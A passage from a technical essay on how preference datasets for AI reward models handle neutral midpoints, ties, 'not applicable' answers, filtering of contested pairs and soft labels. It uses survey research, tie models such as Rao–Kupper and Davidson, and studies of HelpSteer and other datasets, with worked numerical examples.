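| Nanotechnology | 125 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified food | 289 | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Sturgis and colleagues believe many people who chose the midpoint without having an opinion were embarrassed to admit they had none. Among people without an opinion on the European Commission, 46% of those who chose the midpoint said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who said "don't know" straight away. People who see themselves as politically interested have more reason to hide that they don't know.

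Offering "don't know" as an option had little effect on how many people chose the midpoint. The card that interviewers showed in the first survey had not listed it, which might have explained why people with no opinion chose the midpoint. In a second survey of 2,084 people, Sturgis and colleagues printed it on the card for a random half. On the European Commission question, the share saying "don't know" rose from 24.0% to 31.2%, but the midpoint share was 24.7% without the option and 23.9% with it. Even with the option, 74% of the people at the midpoint turned out to have no opinion. On genetically modified food, the midpoint share was 27.6% without the option and 25.0% with it. Adding a "can't judge" button to a rating scale may therefore do little to stop people with no opinion from choosing the midpoint. A follow-up question works better, and only the people who chose the midpoint need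 to answer it.

Turning every "don't know" into a 0 would also be a mistake. In *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, Wetzelhütter (2020) varied whether an online survey about student participation offered a neutral midpoint and a "don't know" option. The survey of 1,282 people found that those who choose "don't know" may not hold a neutral opinion.

The British percentages are probably higher than they would be among people who rate AI responses. Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose topics that few people think about, and they expect fewer hidden "don't knows" on familiar ones. Raters also have the response in front of them and usually no interviewer to impress. The follow-up question may also have raised the percentages, since a mildly neutral person could easily agree with "I don't really have an opinion." Still, when a criterion requires specialist knowledge, such as whether a legal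 citation is correct, many raters may choose the midpoint because they don't know, as British respondents did on nanotechnology.

Sturgis and colleagues recommend keeping the midpoint because a minority of people really are neutral and would otherwise have to invent a preference. They also describe an experiment by Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), who asked people at the midpoint which way they leaned. Counting the leaners on the side they chose did not make the answers more valid, judged by their relationship to other measures. This result is evidence against the idea that most people at the midpoint are concealing a preference, but it does not show whether they are neutral or have no opinion.

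### Options that preference datasets leave out

Rating forms for AI responses differ in which of the five answers they allow. Hitzig and colleagues used a scale that includes 0, while PRBench's scale for criterion weights does not. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately, so two responses tie when they receive the same score. Rao and Callison-Burch note that these raters could not abstain.

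Meta's Llama 3 team had raters rate the preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) mentions a similar scale that ends in "negligibly better". Neither scale has an option for a tie, so raters who find two responses equally good must still pick one. The weakest label will then include both faint preferences and arbitrary picks.

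Leaving out "not applicable" can also inflate a score. Rao and Callison-Burch examined scores for factual correctness in HelpSteer2 with Jev, an AI judge that picks from a fixed list of answers. Unlike the human raters, Jev could answer "cannot assess / not applicable", and it did so for eight responses, most of which contained little to check. One was just "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." Human raters had given six of the eight the top score, defined as including all pertinent facts and containing no errors. They may have reasoned that a reply without claims has no mistakes. A preference model trained on such scores would learn to rate a polite reply as highly for correctness as an accurate answer to a hard question. Eight responses picked out by an AI judge are a small sample, but they show that raters who lack a suitable option don't necessarily choose the middle score.

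Researchers who let raters answer "N/A" still have to decide how to count those answers. In FED, a set of conversations with chatbots, human raters could answer "N/A" to any question. Rao and Callison-Burch sampled 25 whole conversations, each rated by five people. When asked whether the chatbot could recover from its errors, raters answered "N/A" in 29 of 125 cases, usually noting that it had made none. Each conversation's label averages only the remaining ratings, and the result was "yes" for 18 conversations, "somewhat" for 7 and "no" for none.

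Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that most of the people who gave a number had seen an error. If so, the label records whether the chatbot recovered *given that it made an error*, a condition that the criterion doesn't state. Jev answered "not applicable" for 17 of the conversations, including all seven in which at least two people had done so. For the other eight it answered "no", which contradicted the label every time. A second AI judge, Perplexity's Decider, gave a verdict on seven conversations, and each time it answered "no" and contradicted the label. It is hard to tell how much the judges are at fault, because the label and the criterion may not measure the same thing. Using two criteria, one for whether the chatbot made an error and one for whether it recovered, would avoid the problem.

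Averaging can also produce middle labels that few raters chose. In FED's ratings of single chatbot turns, 26.5% of the individual ratings were "somewhat", but 32.6% of the labels were "somewhat" after averaging and rounding. An even split between "yes" and "no" averages to "somewhat", just as an even split between 10 and -10 averages to 0.

### How midpoints change measured agreement

If six people who know nothing about a topic all answer 0, their ratings have a variance of 0, which looks like perfect agreement. When only some people answer 0, the effect depends on what they meant. Suppose five ratings of a criterion are 6, 6, 0, 0 and -6. If the zeros mean "I don't care", all five ratings should count, so the variance is 20.2 and 20% of the ratings have the minority sign. If the zeros mean "I don't know", only 6, 6 and -6 should count, so the variance is 32 and the minority share is 33%.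 With a threshold of 25% on minority signs, the criterion is contested only under the second reading.

Adding a tie option to comparisons can make agreement look better or worse, depending on the measure. Suppose that when raters must choose, 60% pick A and 40% pick B. Two random raters then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Now suppose half of all raters choose a tie when allowed, leaving 35% for A and 15% for B. Exact agreement falls to 0.35² + 0.5² + 0.15² = 39.5%. But if A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and B as 0, the average squared gap between two raters also falls, from 0.48 to 0.23, because they give opposite answers much less often.

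A neutral midpoint also changes how often raters agree by chance. If raters use all the answers equally often, two people answering independently agree half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Raw agreement on a forced choice is therefore not comparable with that on a scale that allows ties.

A midpoint also has no predictable effect on how consistent answers are. Sturgis and colleagues cite analyses by Duane Alwin in which three-point scales were less reliable than two-point scales, which he attributed to uncertainty about what the midpoint meant. But five-point scales were about as reliable as four-point scales, and seven-point scales were the least reliable.

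### Training on ties

Someone building a preference model can discard tied pairs, train on them with a target of 0.5, or use a model that treats a tie as a third outcome.

Developers often discard ties and weak preferences. For Llama 3, Meta's team merged "significantly better" and "better" and discarded the pairs with weaker preferences. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, object that this wastes raters' work. It also makes preferences look stronger than they are. If four of ten raters choose A, two choose B and four call it a tie, discarding the ties leaves A with 67% of the votes, and the Bradley–Terry model learns a score gap of 0.69. Counting each tie as half a vote for A and half for B gives A 60% and a gap of 0.41.

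Liu and colleagues train on that half-and-half target by setting y to 0.5 in the cross-entropy loss, which is then lowest when both responses have the same score. If A scores 0.8 higher than B, its predicted chance of winning is 69%, and a tie label narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.69 - 0.5 = 0.19. The same formula works for finer scales, for example with a target of 0.75 for "slightly better".

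The method's one assumption, which Liu and colleagues call the wisdom of the crowd, is that the average label across raters equals the share of the population that prefers A. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. If the true share is 80%, raters with three options could choose A 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. These labels have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for forced choices with the same average. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a model has less opportunity to fit noise when trained on labels with a middle option than on two-way labels.

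The assumption fails when raters who can't judge a pair choose the tie. If 30% of raters do this and 90% of the rest prefer A, the average label is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, and the learned gap is 1.27 rather than 2.20. The guideline also changes the task, because a rater who finds two responses equal now has to guess how other people would vote.

Models with a third outcome instead predict how often people will declare a tie. In the notation of the Bradley–Terry model, where p is a response's strength, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967 gives:

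P(A wins) = p(A) / (p(A) + v p(B))

P(tie) = (v² - 1) p(A) p(B) / [(p(A) + v p(B)) (p(B) + v p(A))]

The number v is at least 1 and controls how common ties are. Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences, so a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold, which equals log v on the scale of the scores. Davidson's model of 1970 is:

P(A wins) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + 2v √(p(A) p(B)))

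P(tie) = 2v √(p(A) p(B)) / (p(A) + p(B) + 2v √(p(A) p(B)))

Here v can be any number from 0 upwards. With v = 1 in Rao–Kupper or v = 0 in Davidson, ties disappear and both formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which means setting v to 3 for Rao–Kupper and 1 for Davidson. For a score gap of 0.8, the three models then predict:

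| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 69% | – | 31% |
| Rao–Kupper, v = 3 | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Davidson, v = 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |

Davidson's model keeps the ratio between wins for A and wins for B at 2.2 to 1, as in Bradley–Terry, while Rao–Kupper raises it to 3.3 to 1. At this score gap, a tie pulls the scores together with a strength proportional to 0.30 in Rao–Kupper and 0.10 in Davidson, compared with 0.19 when the tie is given a target of 0.5.

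None of these methods can distinguish a pair that all raters consider equal from a pair on which they split evenly. With a target of 0.5, ten ties produce the same loss as five votes for A and five for B. In Rao–Kupper, the probability of a tie equals (v² - 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins), so for a fixed v, one tie moves the scores as much as one vote for A plus one vote for B. In Davidson, it moves them as much as half a vote for each. The learned gap is therefore 0 for both pairs. Estimating v from the data would show how common ties are overall, but not which pairs are disputed. To identify the disputed pairs, the builder still needs to keep the individual votes and measure their spread.

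Liu and colleagues consider tie models unnecessary for reward models, which only have to rank responses, not predict ties. They add that v needs tuning and that a five-point scale would require two more such numbers. The first objection is weaker for a preference model meant to predict people's answers. The second is a matter of convenience, because ordinal regression, the usual method for ordered answers, can estimate v and the other thresholds from the data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* applies ordinal regression to graded labels that include a tie.

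### Experiments with tied labels

The available tests of these methods used ties that researchers constructed, not ties that people declared.

Liu and colleagues started with about 77,000 pairs and had a large reward model estimate what share of people would prefer each response. From those estimates they generated labels with two, three or five possible answers, and trained two small language models on each set as reward models. They averaged the results over five training runs. The table gives pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same data and on RewardBench, a benchmark made from other datasets:

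| Possible answers | Llama 1B, same data | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same data | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Allowing a tie raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 3.5 percentage points for both models, but barely changed it on the original data. Going from three answers to five helped only the Llama model. The benefit of allowing a tie also depended on the training loss. With a hinge loss, which stops pushing two scores apart once they differ by a set margin, it raised the Llama model's RewardBench accuracy by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

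The simulated labels were constructed to satisfy the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption, and none of the ties meant "I don't know". The experiment shows that graded labels help when they are unbiased, but it doesn't show whether human midpoints are unbiased.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. On held-out pairs from the same data, replacing a quarter of the decisive pairs with ties raised accuracy from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear pattern. Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

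Ties had a much larger effect on the predicted probabilities. Without them, Gemma's average cross-entropy loss against the estimated shares was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. With 25% ties, it was 0.60. Llama's loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33. A model trained only on decisive pairs can become extremely confident, and training on ties pushes it to keep some gaps small. So a builder who needs calibrated probabilities has a stronger reason to keep ties than one who only needs to know which response wins.

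Models trained on 75% ties saw only 8,192 decisive pairs, yet on the original data they were at least as accurate as models trained on 32,768. This result leaves unclear whether ties are nearly as informative as clear preferences, because 8,192 decisive pairs may already be enough for this task, and the results include no model trained on that many decisive pairs alone. Without that comparison, Liu and colleagues also have no direct test of their claim that discarding ties would be worse still.

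Chen and colleagues tested ties in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. For two translation tasks, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and rated them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest ratings formed a tied pair. For each prompt in a summarisation task, they treated the pair with the smallest score gap as tied.

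Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse at all three tasks. Ordinary DPO requires a winner, so Chen and colleagues labelled the translation with the marginally higher rating as better. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of forcing a choice between near-equal responses, but it is little evidence about a target of 0.5, which they did not test here. When they replaced Bradley–Terry with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model and labelled the ties as ties, adding them no longer hurt performance.

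The tied pairs also kept the trained models closer to the original model, even in ordinary DPO. This can be useful because developers often want to limit how far training changes a model. It was the main benefit of keeping ties in these experiments, and a developer interested only in task performance could have discarded them without losing much.

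## Dropping contested criteria and items

To drop contested criteria or items, the builder of a preference model chooses a measure of disagreement, sets a threshold, removes whatever exceeds it and rescales what remains. For example, the three criteria for the basic-income prompt have mean ratings of 6.0 for citing evidence, 1.6 for taking a clear stance and 1.2 for brevity. A variance threshold of 10 removes only the criterion about taking a clear stance, which lowers the highest achievable total from 8.8 to 7.2.

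Rescaling means dividing scores by the new total. If the builder kept dividing by the old total of 8.8, a response that met both remaining criteria would score only 82%, lower than an equally good response to a prompt without contested criteria. This matters when a developer averages or compares scores across prompts. Rescaling never changes the order of responses to the same prompt.

Removing the criterion can change the order, though. Suppose two responses both cite evidence, but one is long and takes a clear stance, while the other is brief and takes none. With all three criteria, the long response wins by 7.6 to 7.2. Without the stance criterion, the brief one wins by 7.2 to 6.0. Brevity decides the ranking, although no rater gave it more than 2 out of 10. The three raters who gave clear stances an 8 would presumably choose the long response, and the two who gave them -8 would choose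 the brief one. In this case, dropping the contested criterion produces the ranking that the smaller group wants, so it doesn't make the score neutral between the two groups.

A remaining criterion can also affect scores in much the same way as the dropped one. If the rubric still rewards arguments on both sides, a balanced response keeps much of its advantage over a one-sided one. The builder can check for this by scoring two versions of a response that differ only in whether they take a stance.

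### Criteria, pairs and raters

A builder can drop a criterion everywhere or only for particular prompts. Dropping it everywhere lets the builder pool ratings from many prompts, so the estimate of disagreement is fairly stable. Dropping it prompt by prompt keeps the criterion where people agree on it, but each decision depends on the few people who rated it for that prompt.

Developers who train reward models on raters' overall choices usually have to drop contested pairs entirely, which discards what raters agreed about along with what they didn't. If raters split over responses A and B because of B's stance, but all think A has better evidence, dropping the pair also removes an example of good evidence from the training data.

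*Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark in which each comparison has its own written criterion, discarded 23% of samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because raters reached no consensus on the better response. That 15% is about a fifth of the samples that passed the check on criteria, so stating the criterion explicitly did not prevent disagreement. The raters were a small group of PhD students, who probably differ less in outlook than the general public.

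Removing a rater leaves fewer votes on every item that person rated. The reason for removal can be unrelated to which response the rater preferred. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored information about them, removed 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Screening raters by their agreement with others, however, does depend on their preferences. On questions that split the population 80/20, a careful rater from the majority agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, while an equally careful rater from the minority agrees only 20% of the time.

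### Errors from small panels

Suppose a builder keeps a pair only if three randomly chosen raters all agree. If a share p of the population prefers one option, the probability of keeping the pair is p³ + (1 - p)³. For a pair that splits the population 80/20, this is 0.512 + 0.008 = 0.52, so the rule drops the pair 48% of the time. The rule keeps an evenly split pair 25% of the time (0.125 + 0.125).

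The table gives the probability of keeping a pair under this rule and three others:

| Split in the population | Three raters, unanimous | Five raters, unanimous | Five raters, at most one dissenter | Twenty raters, at most five dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 86% | 77% | 98% | over 99% |
| 80/20 | 52% | 33% | 74% | 80% |
| 60/40 | 28% | 9% | 42% | 13% |
| 50/50 | 25% | 6% | 38% | 4% |

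Increasing the number of raters from three to five under a unanimity rule makes the filter stricter for every pair. With five raters, it drops 67% of the pairs on which people split 80/20 and 23% of those on which 95% agree. Allowing one dissenter restores most of the dropped pairs but also keeps 38% of the evenly split ones. A panel of twenty keeps more of the pairs with a clear majority and fewer of the evenly split ones, but few projects can afford twenty raters per pair.

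Keeping only the pairs on which all three raters agree reduces the share of pairs labelled with the less popular response. On pairs where 80% of raters would prefer one response and 20% the other, a majority of three raters picks the less popular response 10% of the time. When all three agree, that falls to 1.5%. On 60/40 pairs, it falls only from 35% to 23%. On evenly split pairs, the winner is arbitrary, but the model still receives a hard label that looks as reliable as any other.

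Unanimity filters also exaggerate how strongly people prefer the winner. If 80% of raters prefer response A to B, and a pair is kept only when three raters agree, A is the winner in 0.512 / 0.52 = 98.5% of the kept pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to many such pairs gives a score gap of 4.16 instead of 1.39, which is three times too large. In general, if a share p of raters prefer A, requiring n unanimous votes raises the odds in favour of A from p / (1 - p) to (p / (1 - p))^n. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it is multiplied by n. Multiplying every gap by the same number doesn't change the ranking of responses, so a model trained on filtered pairs can have good pairwise accuracy but very poor calibration.

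The same errors affect criteria. Suppose 60% of people would rate "takes a clear stance" 8 and 40% would rate it -8. Three raters all give the same rating 28% of the time. Their variance is then 0, so the criterion passes any variance threshold and enters the rubric with a weight of 8 or -8, larger in magnitude than the 6 for citing evidence. The weight is -8, the opposite of what most people want, 6.4% of the time overall.

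### Which prompts and views disappear

Dropping contested items removes the largest share of data from topics that divide people. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of responses. In 800 pairs, the responses answer practical questions, and 95% of people prefer the same one. In the other 200, they answer questions about values, and people split 60/40. Keeping only the pairs on which three raters all agree leaves about 686 practical pairs and 56 value-laden ones. This retains 74% of all pairs but only 28% of the value-laden pairs, whose share of the data falls from 20% to 7.5%. Requiring five raters to agree leaves only about 18 of the 200 value-laden pairs. Reporting coverage for each topic would show this loss.

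The builder could repeat the surviving value-laden pairs until they make up 20% of the data again. This would restore the topic's share but not the lost information. The model would see the same 56 pairs several times, and about 13 of them would have the less popular response marked as the winner.

Repetition would not bring back the minority's views either. If the same 40% of people dissent on every pair, the unfiltered votes reflect their share accurately. After filtering, those people determine the label on 13 of the 56 pairs, or 23%, and the data contain no record of any disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues also object to treating disagreement as a sign of poor quality, because the excluded items may be the ones that raise hard questions.

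Split votes are common enough for these losses to matter in HelpSteer2, MultiPref and other datasets. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also lists HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM as datasets where raters or AI judges split on a substantial fraction of pairs.

### The HelpSteer filters

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets provide a well-documented example of dropping pairs based on human votes, and a test of how this affects a reward model. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added two raters whenever the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. They then selected the three closest ratings and excluded samples where these still differed by more than two points. They chose this limit to balance the amount of data against its noise, and acknowledged that some differences come from individual preference. Together, their team and the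 vendor that supplied the raters excluded about half of all ratings.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) applied a similar rule to direct comparisons of the same responses. Raters chose a number from -3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), excluding 0, or answered that neither response was valid. The team kept the three closest votes for each pair and dropped the pair if these spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs. For example, a pair with votes of -3, -1, 2 and 3 is dropped because the three closest votes, -1, 2 and 3, span four points. The team also dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average vote rounded to 0. The two steps removed about 30% of pairs and left 7,118. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878, which is expected because the filtering removed the votes and pairs that disagreed most.

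Keeping only the three closest votes can remove the disagreement that the threshold is meant to detect. When five raters each choose A or B, at least three always choose the same response. Votes of -3, -3, -3, 3 and 3 are reduced to three votes of -3, and the pair passes as a unanimous "much better", although two raters strongly preferred the other response. Votes of -1, -1 and 1 average -0.33, which rounds to 0, so the rule drops the pair even though the three raters differ only slightly.

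To test the filter, the team trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with and without it. The table gives pairwise accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 93.7% | 98.0% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Including pairs with a wide spread | 92.7% | 97.8% | 84.2% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Including those pairs and using all votes | 92.3% | 98.6% | 82.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% |

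Keeping the pairs with a wide spread lowered overall accuracy by one point, mostly through lower scores on harder chat prompts and reasoning. Using all votes instead of the closest three lowered it by another 0.4 points. For each model, the researchers reported the score of whichever saved version did best on RewardBench itself. Doing this for all three models makes the comparison fairer, but the scores are not averages over repeated runs. One percentage point is about 30 of the benchmark's 2,985 tasks, so the effect is small and its exact size is uncertain.

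The experiment also gave each restored pair a single winner. Votes of -1, 2 and 3, for instance, average 1.33 and count as a slight preference for response 2. The result is evidence that contested pairs hurt training when labeled this way, but they might not with soft labels. Much of RewardBench consists of choices such as correct against incorrect code, so it is a weak test of whether the filtered model predicts people's preferences on divisive questions.

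The table has no results for removing pairs whose average preference strength is 0. Those pairs would have had no effect on training anyway, because the loss used for these results multiplies each pair's contribution by its preference strength.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same two-point threshold for a much larger dataset of 40,476 pairs, rated by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. They reasoned that a wide spread means the task was too subjective or raters missed something important. Only the second is an error, but the filter treats both alike. They also removed any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid response. If each rater did so 5% of the time at random, this rule would remove 14% of pairs with three raters and 23% of pairs with five.

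The HelpSteer3 team published the pairs with an average preference of 0 but left them out of reward-model training. This excludes a larger share of the multilingual pairs, because their average preferences cluster around 0, while those for general, science and coding prompts in English cluster around -2 and 2. The researchers suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, or that the raters, who came from a different vendor, may have been more willing to give hedged ratings. If the vendor is the cause, the filter has removed multilingual data because of how those raters tend to use the scale.

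### Filters based on reward models

Many datasets record only one winner per pair, so there are no votes to compare. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used reward models instead. They trained ten on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains about 170,000 comparisons of how helpful or harmless responses are. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result over the ten models. They called this average "preference strength", but it doesn't measure how many people preferred the chosen response.

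The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning the models favoured the response the rater had rejected. In one pair with an average close to 0, the user had requested a running routine. The chosen response asked "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the rejected one asked what kind of programme the user wanted.

The researchers then sorted the training pairs by preference strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new 7-billion-parameter model on each. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next 20% were right about half the time. Models trained on stronger pairs did much better, though the model trained on the strongest 10% was not the most accurate. When the researchers started with the weakest pairs and gradually added stronger ones, the model needed a large amount of good data to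 recover from the early harm. When they started with the strongest pairs and left out the suspect ones, accuracy did not fall as training continued.

They concluded that most pairs in the lowest group had incorrect labels. Reversing the winners in that group improved accuracy on held-out pairs. Label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the recorded winner with a slightly smaller number, also reduced the damage from these pairs, but it made almost no difference for pairs with a strength near 0.

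A model trained on these pairs can score below chance even if the labels are correct. The researchers selected pairs whose labels contradict the pattern that the ten models learned from the whole dataset, and a model trained only on exceptions will do badly on typical pairs. Suppose 70% of people want a clear stance, 30% don't, and one person labels each pair without making mistakes. The ten models learn the majority's preference and give negative strength to many of the minority's labels. Reversing those labels makes the 70/30 split look unanimous.

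Comparing the labels with GPT-4's choices gives better evidence of real errors, although GPT-4 is not a human judge. It agreed with the recorded winner on 16.4% of the 500 held-out pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of those near 0 and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest strength. Some labels in the lowest group are probably wrong, but GPT-4 and the reward models may also share preferences that differ from those of the original raters.

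The final accuracy results depend on which labels are used for testing. On the original held-out labels, ordinary training did better than any method that reversed or smoothed the suspect labels. On labels from GPT-4, and on pairs where GPT-4 and the original rater agreed, ordinary training gave unstable results, while the corrected models were steadier. The researchers concluded that ordinary training had overfitted to noise. However, memorising random mistakes in the training data would not help a model predict different people's choices on new pairs, so at least part of what they called noise must be a pattern that recurs in the held-out labels. It could be a consistent error, a preference held by some raters or, as the researchers suspected, a conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

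The corrected reward models did help in reinforcement learning. Language models trained on their scores changed more steadily, and GPT-4 clearly preferred these models' responses when the prompts were harmful. The improvement was smaller for ordinary requests. In a check, GPT-4 agreed with people 91% of the time, while people agreed with each other 93% of the time. This supports using GPT-4 to compare the finished models, but doesn't establish who was right about the suspect pairs.

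The accuracy of this kind of filter depends on its reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) kept a pair's label when two reward models agreed with it and reversed the label otherwise. Human preferences matched 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With one older reward model as the filter, they matched only 69% and 57%, so many of the reversals replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

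When a reward model disagrees with a human label, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model often preferred the rejected response in pairs built from the original HelpSteer's average scores, and describes these pairs as potentially misaligned. Conflicts were less common for code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognise. If so, filtering out conflicting pairs may be safer for code, since the model and the raters are more likely to be judging the same thing.

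### Filters based on raters' consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose filtering ratings by whether each rater answers consistently, so two raters who always give opposite answers can both remain. The filter could exclude raters whose repeated answers differ too much, ratings of items whose scores change between equivalent wordings, or items on which most raters are inconsistent. They warn that these exclusions may also remove valid preferences, and recommend them mainly when the problem is confined to identifiable raters or items.

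In their cheapest version, 5–8% of each person's items are repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each. They suggest first measuring how much attentive raters' answers vary on items with an obvious answer, then setting the threshold for inconsistency 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference. Where this isn't possible, they suggest counting answers as inconsistent if they differ by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale or by at least 3 points on a five-point scale.

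They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but a test of that length can still misjudge raters. Suppose a project excludes anyone who gives the same answer on fewer than 70% of 15 repeated comparisons. A rater whose true rate of repeating an answer is 80% would fail 16% of the time, and a rater who picks at random, matching their earlier answer half the time, would pass 6% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues report no reward-model results for these filters, only that 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped in PluriHarms. The size of the effect is unclear because that figure may combine two filters. In the detailed results, based on repeated samples of five raters, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half of raters was used, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half was used. Together, these 28 flips would be 18.7% of a 150-prompt dataset. If the figure does combine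 them, keeping the consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Some of those would probably also have changed with a randomly chosen half, but the study did not include that comparison.

This test also measured consistency without repeated items. For each rater, the researchers divided the variance of harm scores within a theme, such as weapons, by the variance expected if that rater's scores were grouped at random. They treated a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences. But suppose one rater scores a dangerous weapons prompt 90 and a harmless one 10, and does the same for two privacy prompts. Another rater gives every weapons prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10. The first rater's ratio is above 1 and the second's is 0, even if both would repeat every score exactly. A filter based on this ratio could therefore remove raters for judging each prompt on its details.

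## Down-weighting: soft labels, item weights and modelled variance

The builder of a preference model can keep a contested pair but limit its effect on the scores. With a soft label, the pair keeps its full weight, but the target changes from the hard label "A won" to the share of raters who chose A. With an item weight, the pair keeps its hard label, but the builder multiplies its loss by a number below 1. The two methods train the model towards very different scores.

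### Effects on the score gap

Let z be the gap r(A) - r(B), and let p be the share of raters who chose A. The soft-label loss is

L_soft = -[p log sigmoid(z) + (1 - p) log(1 - sigmoid(z))]

The slope of this loss is sigmoid(z) - p, which is zero at z = log(p / (1 - p)). The loss is therefore smallest at a gap of 0.41 for a 3:2 vote and 1.39 for a 4:1 vote. Training widens smaller gaps and narrows larger ones.

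With a hard label and a weight of w, the loss is -w log sigmoid(z). Its slope is -w(1 - sigmoid(z)), which never reaches zero, so training on the pair keeps widening the gap z at any positive weight. A weight of 0.2 makes each step a fifth as large, so the gap takes about five times as many steps to reach a given size. If the builder drops the pair, z depends only on what the model learns from other pairs.

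The table shows how strongly a 3:2 vote pushes the gap at different points in training. Positive numbers widen the gap in A's favour, and negative numbers narrow it.

| Current gap | Hard label | Hard label, weight 0.2 | Soft label | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | -0.28 | 0 |

At a gap of 0, the soft label and the weight of 0.2 have the same effect. The reason becomes clear when the soft-label loss is split into two parts:

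L_soft = (2p - 1) × [-log sigmoid(z)] + (1 - p) × [-log sigmoid(z) - log sigmoid(-z)]

The part multiplied by 2p - 1 is the ordinary hard-label loss, with a weight of 0.2 for a 3:2 vote and 0.6 for a 4:1 vote. The other part is smallest at z = 0, so it pulls the two scores together, more strongly the further apart they are. In a 3:2 vote, two of the votes for A cancel the two for B, leaving one of the five votes for A. An item weight of 2p - 1 uses only that remaining vote, while the soft label also uses the four cancelled votes as evidence that the scores should be close.

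This matters most when the other training data imply a large gap. Suppose responses that cite more evidence usually win in those data, and A cites so much more that the model would predict a gap of 2, or an 88% chance that people prefer A. Dropping the 3:2 pair does not change that prediction, and a down-weighted hard label pushes it slightly higher. A soft label pulls it down towards 60%, which is an improvement if the vote matches what people want, but not if the two dissenters misread the responses. A probably stays ahead under all three methods, so they can have similar pairwise accuracy and very different calibration.

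Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, consider the pull towards zero a fault. They work with DPO and argue that a language model writing a single answer should give the better one instead of reproducing the split. Their loss is -log sigmoid((2p - 1)z), so an evenly split pair has no effect, the same as if it were dropped, and a 3:2 pair keeps widening the gap between the two answers. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, soft labels left the most likely action in a low-reward region where the training data were concentrated. Hard labels and the new loss moved probability towards better actions.

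In Furuta and colleagues' language model experiments, an AI model rather than people supplied the soft labels. Their new loss produced better responses than hard labels did, while ordinary soft labels performed poorly when most labels showed only moderate confidence. They also found that a model could classify preferences more accurately without writing better responses, so their objection matters less for a preference model meant to predict what people will choose.

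### Soft labels from a few votes

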